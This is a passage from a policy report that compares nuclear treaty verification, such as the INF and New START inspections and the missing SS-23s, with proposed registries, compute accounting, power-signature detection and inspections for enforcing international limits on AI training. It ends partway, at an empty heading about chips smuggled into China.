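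Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Both used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* counts 328 inspections in total since the treaty took effect. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* reports that the two countries had sent 23,609 notifications by 7 April 2022. That is nearly six a day over 11 years, for two arsenals with a combined 1,212 deployed missiles and bombers at the time.

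The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argues that the exchanges gave the United States information and context it could not have obtained in any other way. American satellites could already see much of the Russian arsenal, but a satellite photograph of a closed silo, for example, cannot show which missile is inside or how many warheads it carries.

### The SS-23 missiles missing from the list

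The INF declarations omitted 72 SS-23 missiles, and inspectors did not find the omission. The Soviet Union had transferred the missiles to its allies about two years before signing the treaty, 24 each to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. The United States learned of the transfers only in 1990, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997).

Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, recounts in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) how the gap came to light. The Soviet Union declared 200 SS-23s when it signed the treaty and 39 more when the treaty took effect. In October 1989 it announced that it had met its obligation to destroy them. The following March, East Germany said it was destroying some SS-23s of its own. The 72 transferred missiles were 23% of the 311 that the Soviet Union had declared or given away.

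The Soviet government denied any violation, because the transfers came before the signing and the three allies were not parties to the treaty. The United States replied that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, since it should have declared and destroyed every SS-23. In February 1991 President Bush sent Congress a report on Soviet noncompliance with a special section on the missiles, according to a letter held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991). Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed theirs. Bulgaria and Slovakia still had a few in 1997 and were resisting American pressure to give them up.

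Hyde blamed American intelligence as much as Soviet deception. In 1988 the Pentagon had estimated only that there were "over 75" SS-23s, so it had no figure of its own to challenge a declaration of 200. He thought the United States would never have found out if communist rule in Eastern Europe had not collapsed. Hyde was a sceptic who wanted tougher scrutiny of START, but the dates support him on this point. The inspectors had confirmed that the missiles on the list existed, but they could not know how many should have been on it.

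Inspectors under a chip treaty would start with better information because they could compare the register with sales records, whereas the Soviet Union kept its missile production secret. The SS-23 case shows that this comparison has to start from every chip ever made. If states had to declare only the chips they owned on the day they signed, a government could send some to a friendly non-party the month before and still submit an accurate register.

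The INF Treaty failed in a different way after its inspections ended in 2001, when the 13 years allowed for them ran out. Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, says in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020) that Russia probably began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, and first tested it in 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and formally found a violation in 2014, which Russia denied. The United States eventually withdrew, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. American intelligence detected the violation, but Russia still deployed several battalions of the missile.

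### How the New START exchanges ended

New START's exchanges stopped in stages. Both countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic but kept sending notifications, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Later that year Russia refused to let inspections resume. On 28 February 2023 it declared the treaty suspended and stopped sending notifications, data updates and telemetry. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) calls the suspension legally invalid and says Russia was still withholding the information in 2024.

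In response, the United States withheld its own six-monthly data, telemetry, and notifications about the status and location of its forces, and suspended Russian inspections, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. It stopped the notifications on 1 June 2023, The Washington Times (2023) reported. It continued to announce missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement requires. The exchanges had not resumed when New START expired in February 2026, and the expiry ended the legal duty to resume them.

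Reviewing 35 years of American compliance reports, Ford argues that Moscow kept its commitments better when relations were good and disregarded some of them when relations were hostile, which is when the commitments matter most. He served in the administration that withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty, and he also records that Russia consistently complied with the START agreements up to 2020. The end of the New START exchanges three years later is consistent with his argument. A register of American and Chinese clusters would face the same risk of noncompliance in a crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

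A break in the exchanges would also do more harm to a register of chips than to one of missiles. Countries take years to build missiles and silos, so a list from early 2023 still gives a rough idea of the Russian arsenal. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing as fast as it did in 2025, a three-year-old register would cover only about 4% of current capacity, even if nobody had moved a chip.

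### The case for the comparison

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the fullest argument for learning from these treaties, and it predates the 2025 drafts. Baker reviewed how states verified three groups of nuclear treaties and asked whether similar methods could work for rules on large-scale AI training. He concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those states had already managed with nuclear weapons.

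Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. A government that has published the coordinates of a missile base such as Greenham Common would find it hard to argue that a data centre's address is too sensitive to include in a registry. Baker accepts that the software and data inside are more sensitive, and one of the two preparations he proposes is to develop ways of inspecting chips that protect what is running on them.

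He also suggests preparing by building a limited verification system early and expanding it later. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

Baker also finds that the strongest system in each group has had no known major failure, and he includes the INF and START systems among them. The SS-23s count against this finding if the Soviet Union should have declared them, as the United States held, but not if the treaty never covered them, as the Soviet Union held.

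Scher and colleagues use the precedents more narrowly, to show that governments have already agreed to each kind of duty in their draft. They trace declarations to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers listed their capital ships by tonnage and promised to tell one another when they replaced one. They take from the INF and START treaties the principle that each party verifies the other's compliance itself, which is why their draft gives the United States and China so much of the verification work. The precedents make the draft's duties look less novel, but do not show that those duties would work for chips.

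### Where chips differ from missiles

The INF Treaty covered 2,692 missiles, while the world had about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. But inspectors visit sites, so the number of sites matters more. If the world's stock is now around 50 million H100-equivalents and cluster sizes follow the illustrative curve used earlier for the phased schedule, a few hundred thousand clusters exceed the MIRI threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, but only a few hundred exceed 10,000. These figures are rough, but they show that the number of sites depends heavily on the threshold. Covering only the largest clusters would be about as large a task as covering the INF list. At the pace of the 20 American teams in 1988, visiting 300,000 sites would take nearly four centuries, so the small clusters would have to be consolidated first or only sampled.

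Armies owned the missiles and could be ordered to admit inspectors, while companies own most AI chips. The INF Treaty did cover industry to a limited extent. Soviet inspectors monitored the exits of a rocket-motor plant in Utah, which 400 to 500 vehicles used on an average day, but they had no right to enter the plant. Baker considers nuclear energy inspections a better precedent, in which the IAEA checks national inventories of material that companies hold for civilian use. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States applied to its chemical industry through a 1998 law.

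Countries rarely sell nuclear missiles, and the few transfers of SS-23s were enough to undermine a declaration. Chips are traded constantly, and they also fail. If the operator of Colossus 2 separately reported each of the roughly 2,000 processors it would replace in a year, the site would generate about as many notifications as the American and Russian nuclear arsenals combined.

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile regardless of what its owner intended to do with it, so counting missiles was enough to verify the ban. The most serious weakness in the comparison with compute registries is that a training limit restricts how chips are used, which a count of chips does not verify.

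The INF inspectors did have one problem of this kind. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had stopped making the SS-20 but still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar second stage. American inspectors lived beside the plant all year and installed an X-ray scanner to examine departing railcars. In March 1989 the Soviet side barred them from scanning three railcars, saying the two sides had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready. The dispute was settled after a complaint from the American secretary of state and five days of talks between experts. At former SS-20 bases, inspectors later told the two missiles apart by their radiation, which differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

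The two governments therefore agreed on technical methods for distinguishing a banned object from a permitted one, even though the methods involved military secrets. An SS-25 would still be an SS-25 after the inspectors left, but the operator of a cluster can switch from serving customers to training a model by loading different software. A single inspection therefore proves little about how the cluster will be used the following week. Inspectors would need something closer to START I's telemetry, a continuous record that the operator could not falsify.

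According to Hyde, American officials considered verification good enough if it would reveal a violation in time to prevent a major shift in the military balance. By that standard, the 72 undeclared SS-23 short-range missiles were embarrassing but not dangerous, since both sides had thousands of other nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues set a much stricter standard because they believe nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. If a registry missed 23% of a country's chips, the same share of SS-23s that the Soviet declaration missed, enough would remain for many prohibited training runs. Governments that worry less about a single hidden project could accept a less complete list.

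Negotiators have sometimes narrowed a treaty to what they could verify. In 1963 they left underground nuclear tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty because those tests were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues mention this precedent when they discuss declaring the largest clusters first, and Baker also advises beginning with an incomplete system. A first exchange between the United States and China could cover only clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about as much work as the INF inspections of 1988. Such an exchange would not verify a ceiling as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, since an undeclared cluster just under the size threshold could perform that much computation in little more than a day.

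## How a registry supports limits and pauses on AI training

A registry shows where chips are but not how their owners use them. To enforce a training limit, governments also need rules on what owners may run on declared chips and a way to check what they run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking into four tasks. Inspectors must establish that:

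1. the operator really did the work it declared;
2. that work was within the rules;
3. the declared clusters did no other large job;
4. the state has no undeclared clusters large enough for a violation.

A registry mainly serves the fourth task. It also helps with the third, because inspectors cannot account for all of a cluster's capacity until they know how many chips it has. A violator would target the weakest check, so a complete list of clusters helps little if nobody monitors their use.

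### The training rules in the MIRI draft

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues forbids new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training above 10²³ FLOP on older models. The limits cover a model's initial training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and either side can demand changes. CTB staff first examine the developer's code, data and FLOP estimate. They read sensitive data under supervision, and a log records what they open. The CTB also approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during the run, and the developer reports each one it makes. The CTB can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and for the finished model.

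Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. A state that discovers an illegal run on its own territory must report and stop it.

The articles set these limits for each run and do not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. A developer could train one model in a hundred stages of just under 10²² FLOP and come close to the 10²⁴ ceiling. None of the stages would need approval. For an older model, the same method would far exceed the 10²³ limit. Negotiators could close this gap by counting all of a model's training to date.

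### Accounting for a cluster's capacity

Shavit proposed in 2023 that governments could verify rules on large-scale AI development by monitoring compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, develops this idea. Each data centre would keep a record of what its chips did, and inspectors would check the entries. The operator would then have to show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours were too few for a violation. Harack and colleagues surveyed verification methods in a 2025 Oxford report. Scher and Brundage co-wrote it, and Brundage also worked on the report by Baker and colleagues, so these overviews are not independent of one another.

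A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. On the MIRI drafters' assumptions (8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed), an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time, so the 10²⁴ ceiling equals about 281,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the ceiling in 1.2 days, and 1% of the cluster would reach it in 117 days.

An invented operator of such a cluster might submit this account for 90 days:

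| Use | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers with declared models | 17,300,000 | 80.1% |
| Two approved training runs of 5 × 10²³ FLOP each | 280,000 | 1.3% |
| Weather simulations | 1,104,000 | 5.1% |
| Switched off, according to power meters | 2,700,000 | 12.5% |
| **Unexplained** | **216,000** | **1.0%** |
| **Total** | **21,600,000** | **100%** |

The unexplained hours would be enough for a training run of about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is below the ceiling for a new model, but if the gap continued, the operator could pass that ceiling four weeks into the next period. The limit on further training of an existing model is much lower, and the operator could reach it in 12 days with the missing 1%.

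The largest entry is also the hardest to verify. An operator's logs show how much work the chips did for customers, and inspectors have to convert that into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

Baker and colleagues report that the share of a chip's peak performance achieved in practice can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If inspectors assume 40% for customer service but the operator secretly achieves 42%, the work takes only 16.5 million chip-hours instead of about 17.3 million. The operator could report the other 820,000 as customer service and use them for other work, enough for almost three training runs at the ceiling. Inspectors could assume a higher efficiency to be safe, but an honest operator with slower software would then be unable to explain all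 its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help.

Their report is about large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of chips working for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for three months would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 15 times the MIRI ceiling. At Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s, a run at the MIRI ceiling would use about one part in 8,500 of the site's capacity over 90 days. No accounting method proposed so far is that precise. A run at Aguirre's preferred limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 12%, which inspectors would be much more likely to notice. Accounting therefore suits a high ceiling, but enforcing the MIRI limit depends on recognising forbidden work directly.

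### Re-running a sample of declared work

To check a declared training run, inspectors can pick two successive checkpoints at random and repeat the training between them. If the operator's account is true, the result should closely match the second checkpoint. The operator does not know which segment the inspectors will choose, so it has to keep honest records of the whole run.

A dishonest developer could still invent a plausible training history, for example by joining segments of different runs. Random sampling would probably miss the few joins. Baker and colleagues describe defences that Choi and others tested in 2023. The developer has to start from verifiably random parameters and train on the data in a verifiably random order, and inspectors test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data most recently used to train it. The experiments were limited, and nobody has proved that these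 defences would stop a new kind of forgery.

Inference is easier to repeat. The main obstacle is rounding, because a chip that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that Nvidia hardware can reproduce outputs to the last bit without running slower. The operator has to record a few details, such as how many requests the chips processed together, and avoid one class of operations whose order is unpredictable.

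Inspectors need to check only a small sample of the declared answers. If 1% of them were false, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false answer, however many the cluster had produced. The paper estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors (CPUs) would be enough for continuous checks.

Re-running declared work can show that it was genuine, but it cannot reveal a job the operator didn't declare. It also requires access to valuable models and private data. The usual way to protect them is a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that the inspecting side supplies and operates. The inspected side controls what information leaves the cluster, ideally only a pass or fail verdict. Scher and Thiergart call building one "a tall order".

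### Measuring power and current

During training, thousands of chips often calculate together, exchange results, update the model and then start again, so the site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the whole facility could detect this pattern. On simulated data, their method found at least 96% of the training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

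They also simulated eight ways of hiding training. Only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. Its strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small training experiments, hiding training this way also took 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

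The false-alarm rate over a day was 0.1%. With around 300 clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, that would mean about two false alarms a week, which inspectors already on site could probably resolve. The method is still unproven in real data centres, where several customers may share a building.

Sensors closer to the chip give more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used 1,610 laboratory recordings of electrical current, including 680 of disguised training, some of which was slowed down or mixed with inference. The step that changes a model's parameters causes a characteristic dip in the current, and a single dip can remain visible even between periods of inference.

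These detectors look for signs of training, so a violator may find a disguise that their designers did not anticipate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested the reverse approach, in which inspectors record the GPUs' supply current during each kind of permitted work and later flag anything that does not match. The experiments included training hidden in the spare capacity of chips that were also doing declared inference. The approach's weakness is that it needs a complete set of reference recordings. A customer's new but legal program could look like a violation, and inspectors would need new recordings whenever operators changed their models or software.

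### Network taps and limits on bandwidth

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that sits on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It records a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change. Inspectors can later use the hash to confirm that the operator has shown them the real inputs and outputs, without having stored the traffic themselves. The device would make it harder to take a secretly trained model out of the building, but would not directly prevent the training. To do that, inspectors would also need devices on the internal network.

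Another option is to restrict the network between chips so that large training runs become impractical. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links out of it. The slow links could carry text to customers but not the updates that chips exchange during training. This would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

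The proposal predates the MIRI draft and is poorly suited to the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which one group of 128 H100s could reach by itself in about three months. The same group would need 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the restriction would be a real obstacle if the ceiling were set there.

Better training methods could weaken limits on networking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Google DeepMind research on spreading a training run across distant chips with about a hundredth of the usual communication. The paper concludes that these limits may help in the near term but that their long-term value is increasingly doubtful.

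### Switching chips off

When the MIRI draft requires a shutdown because other checks have failed, inspectors must keep confirming that the chips are off. This is by far the simplest check, because a working chip needs electricity and produces heat. Inspectors would mainly have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

Temporarily shutting down a site is costly, so it is a last resort. Baker and colleagues would respond to ambiguous evidence in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious part of the site more closely, and then demand more intrusive access. A shutdown would follow only in extreme cases. The MIRI draft puts more of the burden on the operator, because a site can lose its power when the checks are inadequate, even if nobody suspects a violation.

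The draft also mentions chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes a complete "kill switch" as too drastic for many threats, since it would also stop legitimate work on the same system. It also cites a finding that hardware enforcement mechanisms are still mostly policy proposals, with no design that an engineer could build.

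### What exists in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools to "pace" automated AI development. Two companies are already running small trials. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that re-runs declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips fitted with network taps, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put instruments on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. These are the developers' own descriptions, and the trials are much smaller than a site with 10,000 chips.

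IFP, an American think tank, has recommended a consortium of government and industry to develop verification tools, shared hardware for testing them, and a "fully verifiable data center", though these are still recommendations.

Some current chips have security features that could sign a record of the chips' work, giving inspectors the most direct view of that work. But these features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite a report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Replacing four million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop chips that governments could monitor remotely.

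A treaty taking effect now would therefore start with resident inspectors, cameras, power meters and shutdowns. It would also rely on people who work at the sites. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the methods closest to ready, since hundreds of employees contribute to a large model (OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4). A state could evade these methods by using a small, loyal team, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the work.

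### A ceiling, a budget and a pause

A registry could support three kinds of limit, which require different evidence:

| Limit | What inspectors must establish | A likely way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on each run | The size of every run, and whether one continues another | Splitting a large run into several small ones |
| Budget for all training | Total training in all of a country's clusters | Declaring training as inference |
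| Pause on training | That no training is taking place | Hiding training among inference |
| Pause with chips switched off | That the chips have no power | Using undeclared chips |

A ceiling permits the most activity, but legal training can conceal illegal training. A budget avoids arguments about where one run ends and the next begins, but it does not directly limit the size of a model, because a government could use its whole budget on one run.

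The easiest budget to verify is a cap on the number of chips a country may own. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would then only have to search for undeclared clusters, not check what the chips were doing. But the cap would have to be very low. A country with 32 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and one with 32,000 could reach 10²⁷. The United States has millions, so even a cap based on the higher figure would require it to give up nearly all of them.

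During a pause, any training would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to measure the size of a run. A detector like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated would be most useful during a pause. A complete shutdown would be even easier to verify, but it would end the AI services that people and companies already use.

A pause also becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that have agreed to pause. If both keep adding chips, a country that secretly resumes training catches up with the most capable existing models sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both countries extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These months depend on the numbers Gan chose,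 but the mechanism is plausible. The registry's 90-day updates would show how fast each side's capacity was growing, so the parties could tell when to tighten monitoring or cap chip production.

### Reinforcement learning and heavy inference

All the limits except a shutdown and a cap on ownership depend on inspectors being able to tell training from inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that many proposed rules on compute rely on this implicitly. Critics object that modern AI development mixes training and inference.

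In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, and only the adjustment looks like conventional training. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but its definitions do not specify whether the operations used to produce the attempts count towards the ceiling. If those operations do not count, a run could use far more compute than its official total.

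Counting both the generation of attempts and the adjustment of the model as training would settle the definition, but inspectors would still need a way to detect reinforcement learning. The laboratory recordings of electrical current covered only fine-tuning. Random data order, one of the main defences against forged training records, does not work when a model generates its own data as it learns. A violator could also split the work, collecting attempts from a declared cluster through ordinary-looking requests and adjusting the model on a few hidden chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that violators with small secret sites will want help from monitored clusters, because most of the computing power is there.

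Heavy inference is a more serious problem, because it can advance AI without any training on the cluster itself. Models can write training data for other models and carry out research. Scher and colleagues judged in their draft that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much in this way. That judgement now looks outdated, because IFP reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time.

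Inspectors could use automated classifiers to search prompts and outputs for forbidden research. Companies already screen requests this way for attempts to make biological weapons. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that inference needs relatively few chips, so the search would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. It would also expose ordinary users' private work to monitoring.

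A clearer definition of training and better sensors may be enough to make a training limit cover reinforcement learning. A training limit would not restrict heavy inference, so governments would have to limit how much computing power one AI system may use, as Aguirre proposes, or switch some chips off. The capacity figures in the registry would then matter more than operators' reports of use.

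## Inspections and the search for undeclared clusters

Inspectors can check an entry in the register by counting the chips at the declared site, but the count doesn't reveal sites that the government left off the register. American inspectors faced this problem in 1988, when they confirmed the missiles that the Soviet Union had declared but could not detect the 72 SS-23s missing from its declaration.

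*How to Catch a GPU* divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. It concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the size of a dangerous cluster shrinks. Inspectors can watch monitored chips one by one, and new chips come from a few factories. But searchers have to distinguish a hidden site from ordinary buildings, and a smaller site resembles more of them. The survey also found that the eight proposals it reviewed focus more on monitored chips than on hidden ones.

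### Routine inspections

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would accompany domestic authorities as they locate and consolidate chips. The inspectors would check inventories and documents, and could enter transport hubs as well as data centres. Verification would be continuous once the chips were in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues compare this with American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

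Routine inspections can reveal some undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking data centres for hidden rooms that could hold an undeclared cluster. They also recommend cameras to show whether anyone removes chips.

The draft's appendix has inspectors investigate every site with unusually high power consumption by day 10, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, but the articles give inspectors access only to "relevant facilities, transport hubs, and records". A government could argue that a smelter is not a relevant facility, and the other side would then need a challenge inspection.

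### Challenge inspections

Article X of the draft sets out the procedure:

1. A party asks the Executive Council for an inspection, on the basis of credible information about dangerous AI activities. The CTB's own analysis can also prompt one.
2. The Council asks for more information, drops the matter, or approves the inspection by consensus.
3. The host state must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. In the meantime, officials from a party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
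4. A team enters the site. Both the host and the state that requested the inspection must have approved its members, and the CTB helps to keep lists of approved inspectors.
5. The team tells the Council only what bears on the agreement.

The 24-hour deadline gives the host more warning than the INF Treaty, which allowed nine hours after inspectors named a site. Under the draft, the United States and China also sit on the Council that considers each request, so either would know of a request to inspect its territory before the 24 hours began.

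Each party would have to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council agreed to change the number. The limit would protect governments from harassment, but other parties would need good information before requesting an inspection. Suppose analysts suspect 200 buildings in one country, and one of them holds a hidden cluster. Inspecting 20 at random would give a 10% chance of finding it within a year. If the analysts could use sales records or an informant to narrow the list to 25 buildings, the chance would rise to 80%.

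### The veto over challenge inspections

The Council at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory or refuse to approve particular inspectors. The Council also decides whether to declare that a state has violated the agreement, so an accused member could block that declaration too.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any party request an inspection of "any facility or location" in another party's territory. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it. Under their draft, an inspection needs the council's approval, so a divided council can block it.

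The Convention's rule would work even with a council of two. Blocking an inspection would require objections from three quarters of the council, which in this case means both members. The United States could therefore inspect a suspected site in China even if the Chinese government objected, and China could do the same in the United States.

A veto makes the agreement easier to sign, since neither government would risk having to admit foreign inspectors to a secret laboratory. But it weakens inspections between those two governments, where they matter most. The fear of concealed clusters is, in the proposal's words, "particularly acute between major powers". Other parties would have no veto. Japan could not block an inspection on its own territory, though the United States could block it on Japan's behalf.

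Blocking an inspection would still be risky, because the other side would probably treat the refusal as evidence of a violation. Article XII lets a party respond to credible evidence of a violation with protective actions, which start with sanctions and can extend to military force as a last resort. A veto would therefore remove the mildest way to resolve a suspicion and leave the more dangerous ones.

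The draft partly addresses this by having each of the two powers independently verify the other's compliance, combining its own intelligence agencies' findings with the CTB's data. Neither would need the other's permission to take satellite photographs. All parties would also promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means or to defeat them through deliberate concealment. Disguising a data centre to hide it from satellites would therefore itself be a breach.

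According to the drafters, the IAEA used intelligence from member states in dealing with Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Similar information led it to demand a special inspection of undeclared plutonium production in North Korea. Such evidence can direct inspectors to a building, but they usually have to go inside to find out what it contains. Negotiators could strengthen the draft by giving the United States and China the right to a few inspections a year, as the INF Treaty did for declared missile sites.

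### What observers can find from outside

Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that those of 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that finding those below 100 could be quite difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* traces these differences mainly to cooling equipment:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
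|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A large site with its own substation and cooling plant | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 117 days |

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers looks out of place on a building that size, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling is less conspicuous because 43% of American commercial buildings have the same type of unit.

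A program that Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images shows the same pattern. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are very weak evidence for where the limit lies. *How to Catch a GPU* says that its figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It also warns that observers could not rule out even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively concealed it.

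Electricity records provide a separate check, because AI data centres draw a high and steady load. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, so inspectors could use the records only to choose which sites to visit. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These estimates predate much of the recent construction. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 MW, but there would be too many smaller ones. Utilities hold the detailed records, so a foreign government would need the host country's cooperation to see them.

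If chips keep improving, the smallest cluster that observers can detect will probably grow in computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that computing performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Scher and Thiergart therefore argue for tracking chips rather than data centres. The later MIRI draft would also ban research into more efficient chips, partly because such chips make data centres easier to conceal.

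Epoch AI searches satellite images for AI data centres by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own, and that satellite images could help monitor a future AI agreement. But the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue hold only about 15% of the world's AI chips. The catalogue covers only large facilities, and Epoch AI told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that the many sites below 100 MW could together have significant computing power.

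Large clusters are easier to find, but they also need less time to break the training limit. If searchers have the same chance of finding a cluster every day, then:

chance of finding it in time = 1 − (1 − daily chance)^(days needed for the run)

To have a 50% chance of finding a cluster of 100 H100s before it reached 10²⁴ FLOP, searchers would need about a 0.6% chance of finding it each day. The required daily chance rises to 6% for 1,000 H100s and about 45% for 10,000. No search is likely to do that well against a finished cluster of 10,000. Searchers have their best opportunity to find a large cluster before its chips are running, because the data centre takes months to build and satellite images show the work from the clearing of the land onwards.

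### Sales records and production monitoring

Sales records can reveal unaccounted-for chips in clusters of any size. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. They expect that even classified government projects bought most of their chips through traceable channels. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many other specialised components, whose suppliers may also know about an undeclared site.

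The survey *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the survey, investigators could probably trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. This is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Inspectors would still need to find out where the traced chips are, but they would know which companies to ask.

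Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is an example of how comparing records works in practice. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs after its founding in 2023, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The comparison reveals a gap of about 50,000 GPUs but does not prove where they went.

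If monitors tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden stock could not grow. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors would then need to search only for chips made before the agreement. It considers secret factories for advanced AI chips infeasible today because they would be too large and complex. Old chips would also fail over the years, and their owners could not easily replace them. But every month without production monitoring adds chips that inspectors would later have to find.

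### Chips smuggled into China

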